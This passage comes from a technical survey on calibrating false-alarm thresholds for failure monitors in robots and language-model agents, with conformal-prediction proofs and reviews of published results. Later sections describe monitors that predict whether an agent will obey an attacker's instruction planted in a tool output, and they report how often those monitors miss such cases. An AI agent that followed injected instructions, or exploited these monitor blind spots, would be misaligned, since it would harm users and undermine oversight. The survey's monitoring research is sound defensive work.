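Counting onsets and adding a pause merge alarms that belong together, but an episode that had a false alarm still has one. Requiring two consecutive crossings can remove the false alarm altogether. With 100 independent steps and $p$ at 5 per cent, it would cut the chance of a false alarm in an episode from 99.4 per cent to 21 per cent. The reduction is much smaller when scores are correlated, because a second crossing tends to follow the first. If it does so four times out of five, four-fifths of the clusters still raise an alarm. Requiring consecutive crossings also delays real alarms by at least one step and misses faults that show up only in isolated spikes. If a fault begins during a pause, the alarm can't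 sound until the pause ends.

### Three different budgets

Let $N$ be the number of false alarms in a nominal episode. "A false-alarm budget" can then mean any of three things:

- $P(N \ge 1) \le \alpha$, a limit on the share of nominal episodes with any false alarm;
- $E[N] \le m$, a limit on the average number of false alarms per nominal episode;
- $N \le C$, a hard cap that no episode may exceed.

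The first suits a trigger whose first alarm ends the agent's part in the episode, for example because the expert then lands the craft. It makes no difference in that case how many more alarms there would have been. The second suits an operator who has to staff a help desk, since the average times the number of episodes gives the workload. The third applies when the helper simply can't take more than a few calls, and it normally covers all requests, useful ones included. (For an agent that runs for months without a natural end, statisticians use the average run length, the mean time to a false alarm.)

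If $N$ is the number of false alarms in a nominal episode, then $P(N\ge1) \le E[N]$, because $N$ is at least 1 whenever there is a false alarm. An average of at most 0.05 false alarms per episode therefore guarantees that at most 5 per cent of nominal episodes have any. But when only 5 per cent of episodes have false alarms, the average can be much higher than 0.05 if the alarms cluster. If those episodes have 20 false alarms each and the rest have none, the average is one per episode.

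### Agents with a limited number of requests

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called HULA that asks an expert for its next move when it is unsure how the task will turn out. The measure of unsureness is the variance of the return $R$, the total of future rewards. Many reinforcement-learning methods already estimate the expected return $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. HULA uses the same experience to estimate the expected square of the return, $M(s,a)$, as well, and then

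$$\text{Var}(R) = M(s,a) - Q(s,a)^2 .$$

The agent asks for help when the variance reaches a threshold. In one test, it had to cross a slippery grid where a random move replaced its chosen one 55 per cent of the time. The variance was highest beside the traps, where a slip would end the episode, and lower far from them.

The paper describes this as making use of a limited budget of expert calls, but the deployed rule does not count calls. Singi and colleagues swept the threshold from high to low and plotted the average return against the number of calls at each setting. The number of calls therefore depends on the threshold, and an operator would have to find a tolerable setting by trial and error. The tests compared HULA with an agent that had trained with the expert available and was penalized for each call. On a map where the agents could see only the nearest cells, HULA did better with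 budgets of more than two and up to eight calls. On another map the penalized agent did better, because it had learned to head for places where it would get help, while HULA avoided them. On the slippery grids, training the penalized agent took about 70,000 expert calls for each setting of the penalty, while training HULA took none.

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also started with a plain threshold, for language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. A second model estimated the chance of success from the current state, and a stronger agent took over for one step whenever the estimate fell below the threshold. The stronger agent improved the situation, but the weaker one then got stuck again, which triggered another call. On the harder tasks, one call per task chosen by the threshold led to 42.5 per cent success, compared with 47.5 per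 cent for about as many calls at random steps. The difference is two of the 40 test tasks, so it is fair to conclude that the threshold was no better than chance.

Their remedy gives a reward of 1 for success and subtracts a penalty $r$ for each request. The value of a state is $V = S - rM$, where $S$ is the expected success from there on and $M$ (not HULA's $M$) is the expected number of requests, with later events discounted in both. A quick calculation on a table of recorded transitions finds the best policy for a given $r$, which is to ask when the extra chance of success exceeds $r$ times the extra requests. They adjust $r$ until the expected number of requests from the starting state matches the budget, and then train a language model to imitate the policy. On the harder tasks, the agent succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time with an average of 1.0 requests. It succeeded 30 per cent of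 the time without help and 67.5 per cent of the time with help at every step, which meant 7.8 times per task.

This limit applies to an average, and the actual average can be higher than planned. One policy was meant to average 1.1 requests per task but averaged 2.2 on the test tasks. A variant whose model was trained only on states along the planned routes was meant to average 0.76 but averaged about five, even on tasks from the training set.

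Neither method enforces a hard cap on calls, though an operator could easily add one. Suppose the lander may call three times per flight and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step. If the steps are independent, the third needless call comes at step 60 on average, and in 99 flights out of 100 the lander has used all its calls before the fault begins at step 166. If the scores are clustered, it could use all three within a few steps unless it has to wait between calls. A cap also doesn't limit the share of calls that are needless. If 980 flights in 1,000 are fault-free and each makes its three calls, the expert answers 2,940 needless calls and at most 60 useful ones from the other 20 flights.

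### A monitor with an AUROC of 0.97 and three warnings per clean episode

Few studies publish both a step-level AUROC and a count of warnings per episode for the same monitor. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) does. OpenVLA is an openly available model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Mahato and Ren ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks. With a black rectangle over part of the image, it succeeded in 17 of the 100 episodes, down from 57 without the rectangle. They recorded the network's internal activations at every step and fitted a logistic regression to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Their best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.972 within failed episodes with the rectangle, counting the last 15 steps before failure as positives.

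They then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from clean episodes, those without the rectangle. A warning needed two consecutive crossings, lasted three steps, and led to a five-step pause. Even so, this monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per clean episode, although warnings were active for only 2.63 per cent of the steps.

The two figures together imply episodes of about 380 steps, about 19 of which would be above a 95th-percentile threshold. If those 19 occurred independently, two in a row would trigger less than one warning per episode on average. There were more than three warnings per episode, so the steps above the threshold must have been clustered.

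The number of false alarms per episode depends more on the threshold than on the monitor's quality. A 95th-percentile threshold flags 5 per cent of clean steps, however good the detector is. Mahato and Ren tested six monitors with AUROCs from 0.585 to 0.972, and all of them gave between 3.32 and 6.05 warnings per clean episode. One with an AUROC of 0.952 gave 3.97, and one with 0.801 gave 4.32. A better ranking reduces false alarms only if someone uses it to raise the threshold, and the study doesn't report how many failures the best monitor would still catch at a higher threshold.

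Some of the warnings counted in the 3.32 average may have been right, because "clean" means that the image was unobstructed, and the robot still failed in 43 of those 100 episodes. Mahato and Ren counted the warnings on the same episodes they had used to set the threshold, and they point out that this is a calibration check, not an estimate for new episodes. The robot also carried out a dummy action during each warning, which may have changed what followed. Finally, the average doesn't show how many episodes had no warning.

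The AUROC also has weaknesses. The episodes for fitting and testing had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the team shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same monitor's AUROC fell to 0.689.

### How novelty benchmarks keep score

Benchmarks for novelty detection in reinforcement learning mostly evaluate detectors step by step. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) introduced faults at random moments into seven simulated tasks, including the lander. They computed an AUROC within each test episode, comparing steps after the fault with steps before it, and averaged the results over episodes. They used a running total of the scores (the CUSUM method) to raise alarms, and defined the false-alarm rate as the share of nominal steps with an alarm. The rate was roughly 10 per cent, which they consider far too high for practical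 use, and they call for an improvement by orders of magnitude.

In the lander results, the best detector for sensor faults had an AUROC of 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent. These results are compatible because a perfect score within every episode means only that some threshold separates the steps of each episode, and that threshold can differ between episodes. The alarms were in any case based on the running total.

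Comparing late steps with early ones also inflates the AUROC of any detector whose scores rise with time, so Mittag and colleagues compare each step after the fault with the same-numbered step of a fault-free flight from the same start. Under this comparison, the average AUROC of the detector with the steepest drift fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, report that Haider and colleagues, who introduced the prediction-error detector used on the lander, also measured performance by AUROC. Nasvytis and colleagues criticize earlier work for basing each decision on a single step's score, although Danesh and Fern's alarms did accumulate scores. They add faults that persist from step to step, such as a smudge on a camera lens, and a detector that accumulates evidence. They evaluate the detector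 by several measures, including AUROC and the number of steps it needs to detect a fault.

Neither these AUROCs nor Danesh and Fern's false-alarm rate gives the share of fault-free episodes without a false alarm. The lander benchmark does report results at particular thresholds. Under the severe fault, the prediction-error detector has an AUROC of 0.927, but a threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of the faulty steps also flags 17 per cent of the fault-free ones, or about 57 of the 334 steps after the onset. The detector's actual alarm threshold, the highest held-out fault-free score, is much stricter. At that threshold, the first alarm came 297 steps after the onset on average, where 334 stands for no alarm.

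In their later study of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues also measure the alarm rate within clean episodes. For all but one detector, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean step scores. The tasks last 500 or 1,000 steps, so an average clean episode should have about 25 or 50 steps above the threshold. For the accumulating detector from Nasvytis and colleagues, they instead set the threshold using the highest value from each clean episode.

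## How can a threshold be set from nominal rollouts alone?

To keep a per-episode budget, an operator needs only the highest score from each nominal episode. A trigger with a constant threshold gives a false alarm in a nominal episode exactly when the highest score exceeds that threshold. The operator doesn't need to model the number of steps or how they depend on one another, because the highest score already reflects both. Each 500-step flight of the lander gives one number, and thirty flights are enough to set a usable threshold, although they were too few to set a rate of 0.01 per cent per step.

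### The recipe and its proof

The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that derive error guarantees from the ranks of past scores. Let $\alpha$ be the budget, here the largest acceptable share of nominal episodes with any false alarm. The operator then

1. runs the agent with the trigger switched off until there are $m$ nominal episodes;
2. notes the highest score in each of them, $M_1, \dots, M_m$;
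3. sorts these maxima from lowest to highest;
4. takes as the threshold $\tau$ the one in place $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

During deployment, the trigger fires whenever a score exceeds $\tau$. A new nominal episode raises one or more alarms with probability at most $\alpha$, provided that the $m$ calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs of the same agent under the same conditions are exchangeable.

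The proof takes a few lines. Suppose first that no two maxima are equal, and rank the new episode's maximum $M_{m+1}$ together with the other $m$. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks. It exceeds $\tau$ only if its rank is higher than $k$, and there are $m+1-k$ such ranks. Therefore

$$P(M_{m+1} > \tau) = \frac{m+1-k}{m+1} \le \alpha,$$

because $k$ is at least $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$. Ties can only lower the probability, since a score equal to $\tau$ raises no alarm.

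With 19 episodes and a budget of 5 per cent, $k$ is $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. The new episode sets off an alarm only if its maximum is the highest of all 20, which has a one in 20 chance. With 18 episodes, $k$ would still be 19, but there are only 18 maxima, so the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite and the trigger never fires. The minimum number of episodes is therefore 19 for a 5 per cent budget, 9 for 10 per cent and 99 for 1 per cent.

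The proof does not depend on what the score measures or how the agent works. In practice, a poor choice of calibration episodes is the easiest way to break exchangeability. If an operator calibrates on flights that the detector was also trained on, the scores will tend to be too low, and so will the threshold. Calibration episodes with a shorter time limit than the real ones have the same effect, because a longer episode has more chances to reach a high score. Flights by a human expert also cannot replace the agent's own.

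The guarantee also limits the false-alarm rate across all nominal episodes together, not within each kind of episode. If 4 per cent of the lander's good flights carry unusually heavy cargo, all of those flights could raise alarms without exceeding a 5 per cent budget.

### Nineteen rollouts on a surgical robot

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe with exactly these numbers in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They used four tasks learned from human demonstrations. Two were in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two were on a real research robot (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt). From the same demonstrations, the detector learned a model of how the camera image should look a few steps later, given the recent images and the robot's commands. Its score is high when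 the real image is improbable under that model.

In this study, a rollout is "nominal" if the robot completed the task. For each task, the team took 19 successful rollouts and fixed the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. The test set had 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. Ninety of the failures happened without interference, and the team provoked the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, freezing the camera or covering the image with drops of artificial blood. A failure counted as detected only if the score exceeded the threshold at or after the point where human annotators judged that the trouble had begun.

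Using the robot's wrist camera, the detector caught 306 of the 320 failures (95.6 per cent) and raised false alarms in 2 of the 80 successes (2.5 per cent). Across four differently trained copies of the model, it caught an average of 93.4 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in an average of 4.7 per cent of successes.

Both false alarms came from the 20 successful ring placements, which makes 10 per cent for that task. Does this break the 5 per cent bound? Suppose the bound holds exactly. At least two of 20 new rollouts exceed the highest of 19 old ones only if the two highest of all 39 are both new, and the probability of that is

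$$\frac{20 \times 19}{39 \times 38} \approx 0.26.$$

So the result is unremarkable. A weaker detector in the study, which scored the error of a single predicted image, raised false alarms in 4 of the 20 successful tissue retractions. By the same calculation, the probability of that is about 6 per cent. The study calibrated 14 detectors, counting each camera separately, and tested each on four tasks, so one such outcome is not surprising either. Over all 80 successes, 13 of the 14 detectors had false-alarm rates below 5 per cent.

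### An average over calibration sets

These calculations account for random variation in both the new episodes and the 19 used to set the threshold, so the 5 per cent guarantee is an average over both. An operator, however, calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, and that threshold's true false-alarm rate may differ from 5 per cent.

How high might this rate be? Call the true rate $R$, and consider the 5 per cent of nominal episodes with the highest maxima. $R$ is above 5 per cent only if none of the 19 calibration episodes happens to come from that group. Each avoids it with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38 per cent. For any rate $x$, when the maxima have a continuous distribution,

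$$P(R > x) = (1-x)^{19}.$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. Its average is 1/20, consistent with the proof, but it has a long upper tail. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $x = 1 - 0.05^{1/19}$, or 14.6 per cent, so in one calibration out of twenty the true rate is higher than 14.6 per cent. On 980 nominal episodes, that would mean more than 143 needless calls, compared with the 49 in the budget.

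To be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is at most 5 per cent, the operator can keep the largest maximum as the threshold and collect more episodes until

$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4 .$$

A false-alarm budget of 5 per cent requires 59 nominal episodes. For a budget of 10 per cent, the same calculation with 0.90 in place of 0.95 gives 28.4, so 29 episodes are enough. A budget of 1 per cent requires 299 episodes.

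More episodes do not give this assurance if the operator keeps using the original rule for the rank. With 59 episodes, that rule selects the third-highest maximum, and the average rate goes back to 5 per cent. In general, $R$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $m+1-k$ and $k$, which leads to these figures:

| Nominal episodes | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
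|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | highest maximum | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 59 | third-highest | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| 59 | highest | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 99 | fifth-highest | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| 999 | fiftieth-highest | 5.0% | 6.2% |

On average, the certified threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent, below the 5 per cent budget, so it misses some failures that a lower threshold would catch. It also depends on a single episode, so one unusual flight among the 59 can push it far too high. Using the second-highest maximum guards against this, but certification at 5 per cent then requires 93 episodes.

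A guarantee on the average false-alarm rate suits someone who calibrates many triggers separately, such as a company with a hundred robots on a hundred different tasks. Some triggers will exceed the budget and others will stay below it, so the total number of calls should be close to budget. An operator with a single lander can't rely on that. If the operator flies thirty further fault-free flights and sets the threshold at the highest score, the average false-alarm rate is 1/31, or 3.2 per cent, but the upper bound is 9.5 per cent, which certifies a budget of 10 per cent but not one of 5 per cent.

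Robot studies seldom collect that many rollouts. Huang and colleagues used 19 successful rollouts for each task. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, used 50 in simulation but only 10 for each real-world task. With 10 rollouts, the rank in the recipe exists only for budgets of 10 per cent or more, yet the paper reports results averaged over ten budgets from 1 to 10 per cent.

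### Constant thresholds and moving ones

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes in detail STAC, a 2024 detector that is an early version of the recipe for robots that learn from demonstrations. STAC monitors robots that plan a sequence of moves, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. Each time the robot plans, STAC samples many possible plans and measures how far the overlapping parts have shifted since the previous round. The shift is large when, for example, a robot wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. STAC adds up these measurements over the episode.

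The score is a running sum of non-negative terms, so it never decreases, and each episode's highest score is its final one. Agia sets the threshold at the $1-\delta$ quantile of the final scores of successful rollouts, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm budget, and states the same guarantee for a whole episode.

A constant threshold suits a running total badly. It has to be higher than nearly everything a normal episode accumulates by its end, so a fault near the start may take a long time to reach it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore made the threshold vary with time. Their method, FAIL-Detect, splits the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$, and a scale $w_t$ for how much the scores normally spread there. (In one version the scale is constant.) For each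 rollout in the second group, the method finds the largest deviation from $\mu_t$ over all steps, measured in units of $w_t$. A high quantile $h$ of these largest deviations sets the width of the band, and the threshold at step $t$ is

$$\tau_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t .$$

The band is a constant threshold on a rescaled score, because $s_t$ exceeds $\tau_t$ exactly when $(s_t - \mu_t)/w_t$ exceeds $h$. The proof above still holds if $\mu_t$ and $w_t$ are estimated from one group of episodes and $h$ is set from a second group of $m$ episodes, as the $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of their maximum rescaled scores. The first group then no longer counts towards $m$.

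Xu and colleagues tested STAC's score with both kinds of threshold on simulated tasks. In one, the robot had to put a square nut on a rod, and successful attempts took 151 steps on average. The average detection came at step 352 with the constant threshold, long after a successful robot would have finished, and at step 119 with the band. The band gave earlier detections in all eight test settings and had the higher "weighted accuracy" in five. That measure weights the detection rate by the share of rollouts that succeed, so when 90 per cent succeed, as on this task, false alarms barely affect it.

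In the surgical study, bands gave mixed results. With the wrist camera, the team's own score caught 95.6 per cent of failures with 2.5 per cent false alarms under a constant threshold, and 87.5 per cent with no false alarms under a band. A band slightly improved both figures for logpZO, the score that Xu and colleagues recommend. For a score based on the spread of the robot's planned actions, a band reduced detection from 29.4 to 10.0 per cent and raised false alarms from 0 to 17.5 per cent. A band probably helps most when normal scores rise and fall at about the same moments in every episode, and does harm when episodes run at different speeds.

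### The missing "plus one"

The guarantee for a band depends on the rank of $h$. Xu and colleagues define $h$ as the plain $1-\alpha$ quantile of the $m$ largest deviations, without adding one for the new episode. FIPER describes its band the same way, although its appendix uses the corrected rank for constant thresholds. The exact bound no longer holds with the plain quantile.

The size of the error depends on $m$. The table shows the average false-alarm rate for a 5 per cent budget. Its plain quantile is the lowest calibration value with at least 95 per cent of the values at or below it. Software that interpolates between values would set the threshold even lower.

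| Episodes for $h$ | Corrected rank | Average rate | Plain quantile | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | none (no alarms) | 0% | 12th | 7.7% |
| 20 | 20th | 4.8% | 19th | 9.5% |
| 23 | 23rd | 4.2% | 22nd | 8.3% |
| 629 | 599th | 4.9% | 598th | 5.1% |

In simulation, Xu and colleagues set the width of the band from 70 to 693 rollouts, and with several hundred the omission hardly matters. On real robots they had only 12 to 23, so the average false-alarm rate can be well over the stated 5 per cent, and nearly double it at 20 episodes, even if conditions do not change. They observe that changing $\alpha$ has little effect on the real tasks, because with so few rollouts the quantile is the same for all small values of $\alpha$.

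FIPER also departs from the recipe by training one of its two detectors on the same successful rollouts that it later uses for calibration. The paper acknowledges that the proof requires separate sets, but reports that using the same rollouts for both worked well in its experiments.

### Two scores, joined by "and" or "or"

FIPER fires only if two scores exceed their thresholds at the same step. The first measures the novelty of camera images. A network learns to reproduce the output of a second, randomly initialized network on images from successful rollouts, and its error grows when an image is unfamiliar. The other score measures indecision. The robot draws a batch of possible action sequences, the detector sorts the resulting positions into small cells, and the score is high if the positions are scattered over many cells. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two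 tight clusters, which score much lower than a diffuse cloud.

Suppose each score has been calibrated separately, with budgets $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for a whole episode. If both must cross at the same step, every false alarm requires a crossing by the first score and also one by the second. The combined rate is therefore at most the smaller of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, however the scores depend on each other. If either is enough, the false alarms of both count, and all one can say in general is that

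$$P(\text{any false alarm}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 .$$

If two detectors each have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an alarm from either one counts, the combined rate can reach 10 per cent. It would be 9.75 per cent if the detectors were independent. With separate thresholds, the operator has to split the budget to stay within 5 per cent, for example into 2.5 per cent for each detector, which raises the minimum number of calibration episodes from 19 to 39. The operator can avoid the split by dividing each detector's score by a scale fixed in advance and keeping the larger result at each step. This gives a single score with a single threshold, so 19 episodes are enough again.

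FIPER's results for the two rules, averaged over five tasks and ten budgets between 1 and 10 per cent, show how much the choice matters:

| Threshold | Caught, "and" | False alarms, "and" | Caught, "or" | False alarms, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Set separately for each step | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |

The thresholds in the last row are per-step, so false alarms accumulate over the episode. The paper states that its guarantee does not apply to them. FIPER's main results still use them because they did best on a measure that also rewards early alarms.

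Even the constant threshold joined by "and" gave false alarms in 13 per cent of successful rollouts, although the budgets averaged 5.5 per cent. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* attributes the excess to broken exchangeability, since many test rollouts used changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. It suggests that separate training data and more calibration rollouts might help.

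Huang and colleagues raised an alarm when either of their two camera views flagged a failure, but did not split the false-alarm budget between the views. The guaranteed limit on the pair's false-alarm rate is therefore 10 per cent, though the observed rate was still 2.5 per cent. Adding the second camera raised detection only from 95.6 to 96.2 per cent of failures. Requiring both cameras to agree removed the false alarms, but detection fell to 45.6 per cent because the fixed camera alone missed more than half of the failures.

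Adding an uncalibrated detector is riskier. Sentinel, the full system that Agia describes, runs STAC alongside a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot's task is progressing. The robot stops if either gives a warning, but the guarantee covers only STAC. Huang and colleagues used a smaller model in a monitor inspired by this idea. When given the wrist camera's video, it raised false alarms in 13 of the 20 successful ring placements. If such a monitor can stop the robot on its own, calibrating the other detector will not keep the pair's false alarms within budget.

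### No guaranteed detection rate

All these bounds concern nominal episodes, and they hold for any score, including a useless one. A trigger that scored each step with a random number would stay within a 5 per cent false-alarm budget but would catch only about 5 per cent of failures of the same length.

In the surgical study, detection rates varied widely under the same calibration. One detector used the same model of future images as the best detector, but scored how uncertain the model's predictions were. With the wrist camera, it raised no false alarms and caught 4.1 per cent of failures. Detection also varied with camera position. When the robot had an insecure grip on the needle, the best detector caught 18 of 20 failures from the wrist camera and none of 20 from the fixed camera.

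Some of the missed failures result from having so few calibration episodes, because a threshold set at the largest of 19 maxima is often higher than it needs to be. With the locked thresholds, an image-novelty score with the fixed camera caught 25.0 per cent of failures. It caught 48.8 per cent when the team set the thresholds afterwards, allowing one false alarm in the 20 successful test rollouts of each task.

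KnowNo, a method by Ren and colleagues for robots that take instructions through a language model, instead uses conformal prediction to control failures and lets the number of requests for help vary. If the robot is told to put away "the cup" when there are three on the table, the model proposes several actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every action whose probability is above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

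Calibration uses example instructions labelled with the right action to set the cut-off, so that the right action scores above it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, for a chosen error rate $\varepsilon$. If the person asked for help always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the action, the task succeeds at least that often. The guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks. A language model that separates the actions poorly leaves several above the cut-off for nearly every instruction, so the robot almost always asks and still meets its success target.

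An operator with a false-alarm budget needs to set the false-alarm rate, but KnowNo and the FPR at 95 per cent TPR each hold a different quantity fixed. Both also need labelled examples of the difficult cases.

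## How do monitors with high AUROC perform under a fixed false-alarm budget?

At its locked threshold, the best surgical detector caught more than nine in ten failures. Monitors for language-model agents have had much more mixed results. Four studies from 2026 report both how well such monitors rank cases and how many they catch at a fixed threshold. The share caught ranges from none to nearly all, and how well a monitor ranks cases is often a poor guide to how many it catches. One study appeared at a workshop, one is due at a conference in November 2026, and two are preprints. Three have a single author, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

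### Four settings with locked thresholds

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited monitors that read a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A probe, a small classifier trained on these numbers, turns them into a score. For comparison, Gao also audited monitors that read only the visible text and joint monitors that use both text and activations.

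| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit of counting | Nominal units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether an input is high-stakes | input | 69 |
| LASR | whether the model will refuse a request | request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | security case, ten attempts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a browser agent will fail | task template | 23 |

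Only the last two settings involve an agent at work. In the other two, the monitor scores a single input before the model answers.

Gao set every threshold from the highest scores of nominal calibration units, using the stricter conformal rule, which keeps the true false-alarm rate within budget with 95 per cent confidence. The thresholds then stayed locked for the test. Gao also decided beforehand that a monitor should catch at least 80 per cent of positives at both budgets. These are the results for the joint monitors:

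| Setting | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught | False alarms, 10% budget | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

None of the monitors reached 80 per cent detection at either budget. The activations were still useful in the first two settings. On high-stakes inputs, adding them to the text-only monitor raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised detection at the 5 per cent budget from 38 to 64 per cent.

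Both analyses are retrospective, since earlier results on the same benchmarks were already known. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data. On the other 762, the joint monitor caught 70.7 per cent at the 5 per cent false-alarm budget, so the overlap made little difference.

A monitor with a high AUROC can perform poorly under a fixed false-alarm budget for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. There may be too few calibration episodes to set the threshold well, some nominal episodes may score as high as real failures, or conditions may change after calibration.

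### Too few calibration episodes

ST-WebAgentBench is the clearest case of having too few nominal units to certify a false-alarm budget. It had 23, but certification with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 for a 10 per cent budget and 59 for a 5 per cent budget. Only an infinite threshold satisfied the rule, so the monitors never fired. Their false-alarm rate was therefore zero, which Gao rightly does not count as a success.

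At a 5 per cent budget, the 23 units would have been enough for the weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. If the threshold had been the highest of their maxima, the false-alarm rate would have averaged 1 in 24, or 4.2 per cent, although its upper bound with 95 per cent confidence is 12.2 per cent.

The small number of calibration units also affected the result on high-stakes inputs, though less visibly. With 69 units, the certified threshold for a 5 per cent budget is the highest calibration score, which a new nominal input exceeds only 1 time in 70 on average. The joint monitor's false-alarm rate in the test was 0.7 per cent, so its 64 per cent detection rate reflects a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent rather than the 5 per cent allowed. With several hundred more nominal inputs for calibration, the operator could have lowered the threshold and caught more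 high-stakes inputs.

It is hard to predict how much more a monitor would detect with more calibration data. LASR had 372 calibration requests, enough to set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score under the 5 per cent budget. When Gao also tried a threshold at the plain 5 per cent level, without the margin for confidence, the activation monitor's detection rate rose only from 71.9 to 74.8 per cent. Most of the refusals it missed scored below ordinary requests that the model went on to answer, and more calibration data would not change those scores.

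### Overlap among the highest scores

Fixing that monitor would require a better score. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to maximize the partial AUROC up to a 10 per cent false-alarm rate instead of ranking well overall. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so anyone choosing by AUROC would have rejected the new monitor. But at the 10 per cent budget it performed better, with detection rising from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent and false alarms falling from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent.

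Gao tried this after the test results were known, so the gain may be partly luck. In a separate version aimed at the 5 per cent budget, detection fell from 71.9 to 57.4 per cent. Training for the budget is a reasonable idea, but this experiment doesn't show that it works reliably.

The overlap is much worse in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools on a user's behalf and one of the tools returns text containing an attacker's instruction. The monitor reads the activations just before the agent's next action and predicts whether the agent will carry out the instruction. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the agent can carry out the instruction on some runs and not on others.

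An operator who lets the agent retry has to deal with the whole case, so Gao counted cases. A case has a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold, and a detection if any of its unsafe attempts does. Of the 82 usable cases in the test, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 had both and count toward both the false-alarm and detection rates.

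One monitor, which averaged the activations over the entire request, had the highest AUROC in this setting, 0.922 over single attempts. Of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5 per cent budget and 4 at the 10 per cent budget. Gao declines to plot AUROC against the detection rate because the first is calculated over attempts and the second over cases. But the two figures are compatible. AUROC is high when a monitor scores most unsafe attempts above most safe ones, while the threshold has to exceed the highest safe score in nearly all of the 100 calibration cases, and each case has several chances to produce an unusually high score.

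The sample of 38 cases is small, two short of the minimum Gao set in advance, but it is large enough to rule out a good trigger. A monitor that caught 10 per cent of such cases would have less than a 2 per cent chance of missing all 38.

The choice of unit also affects the detection rate, though the evidence on how much is limited. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5 per cent budget, compared with 2 of 38 over ten attempts. But only four of the ten single attempts had enough nominal cases to certify a threshold, and across those four the detection rate ranged from 5 to 36 per cent.

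### Failures that end too soon

The highest-scoring healthy episodes may also outscore failures because the failures had no time to build up a high score. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a monitor that needs several steps to gather evidence. The monitor turns each step of an agent's run into a list of numbers describing the agent's text, its confidence in its words and the tool it used. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict the next list, and the monitor keeps a running total based on the network's errors. The threshold is a high quantile of the largest total from each healthy run, so the false-alarm budget is set per episode.

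Dubey tried the monitor on two benchmarks from other teams, with these results at a 5 per cent budget:

| Benchmark | Runs | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj-2K | 1,882 | 0.745 | 4.8% |
| ATBench | 604 | 0.779 | 31.1% |

The AUROCs differ by 0.034, but one detection rate is more than six times the other. On AFTraj-2K, the monitor did about as well at that budget as random scores would, so nearly all of its advantage over chance must come at higher false-alarm rates.

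Dubey attributes the AFTraj-2K result to short failures. Most of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, and the monitor caught none of those. The reported percentages are enough to work out approximate numbers for the rest:

| Steps left after onset | Failed runs | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | about 470 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | about 250 | about 10 |
| 9 or more | 53 | 27 |
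| All | 771 | 37 |

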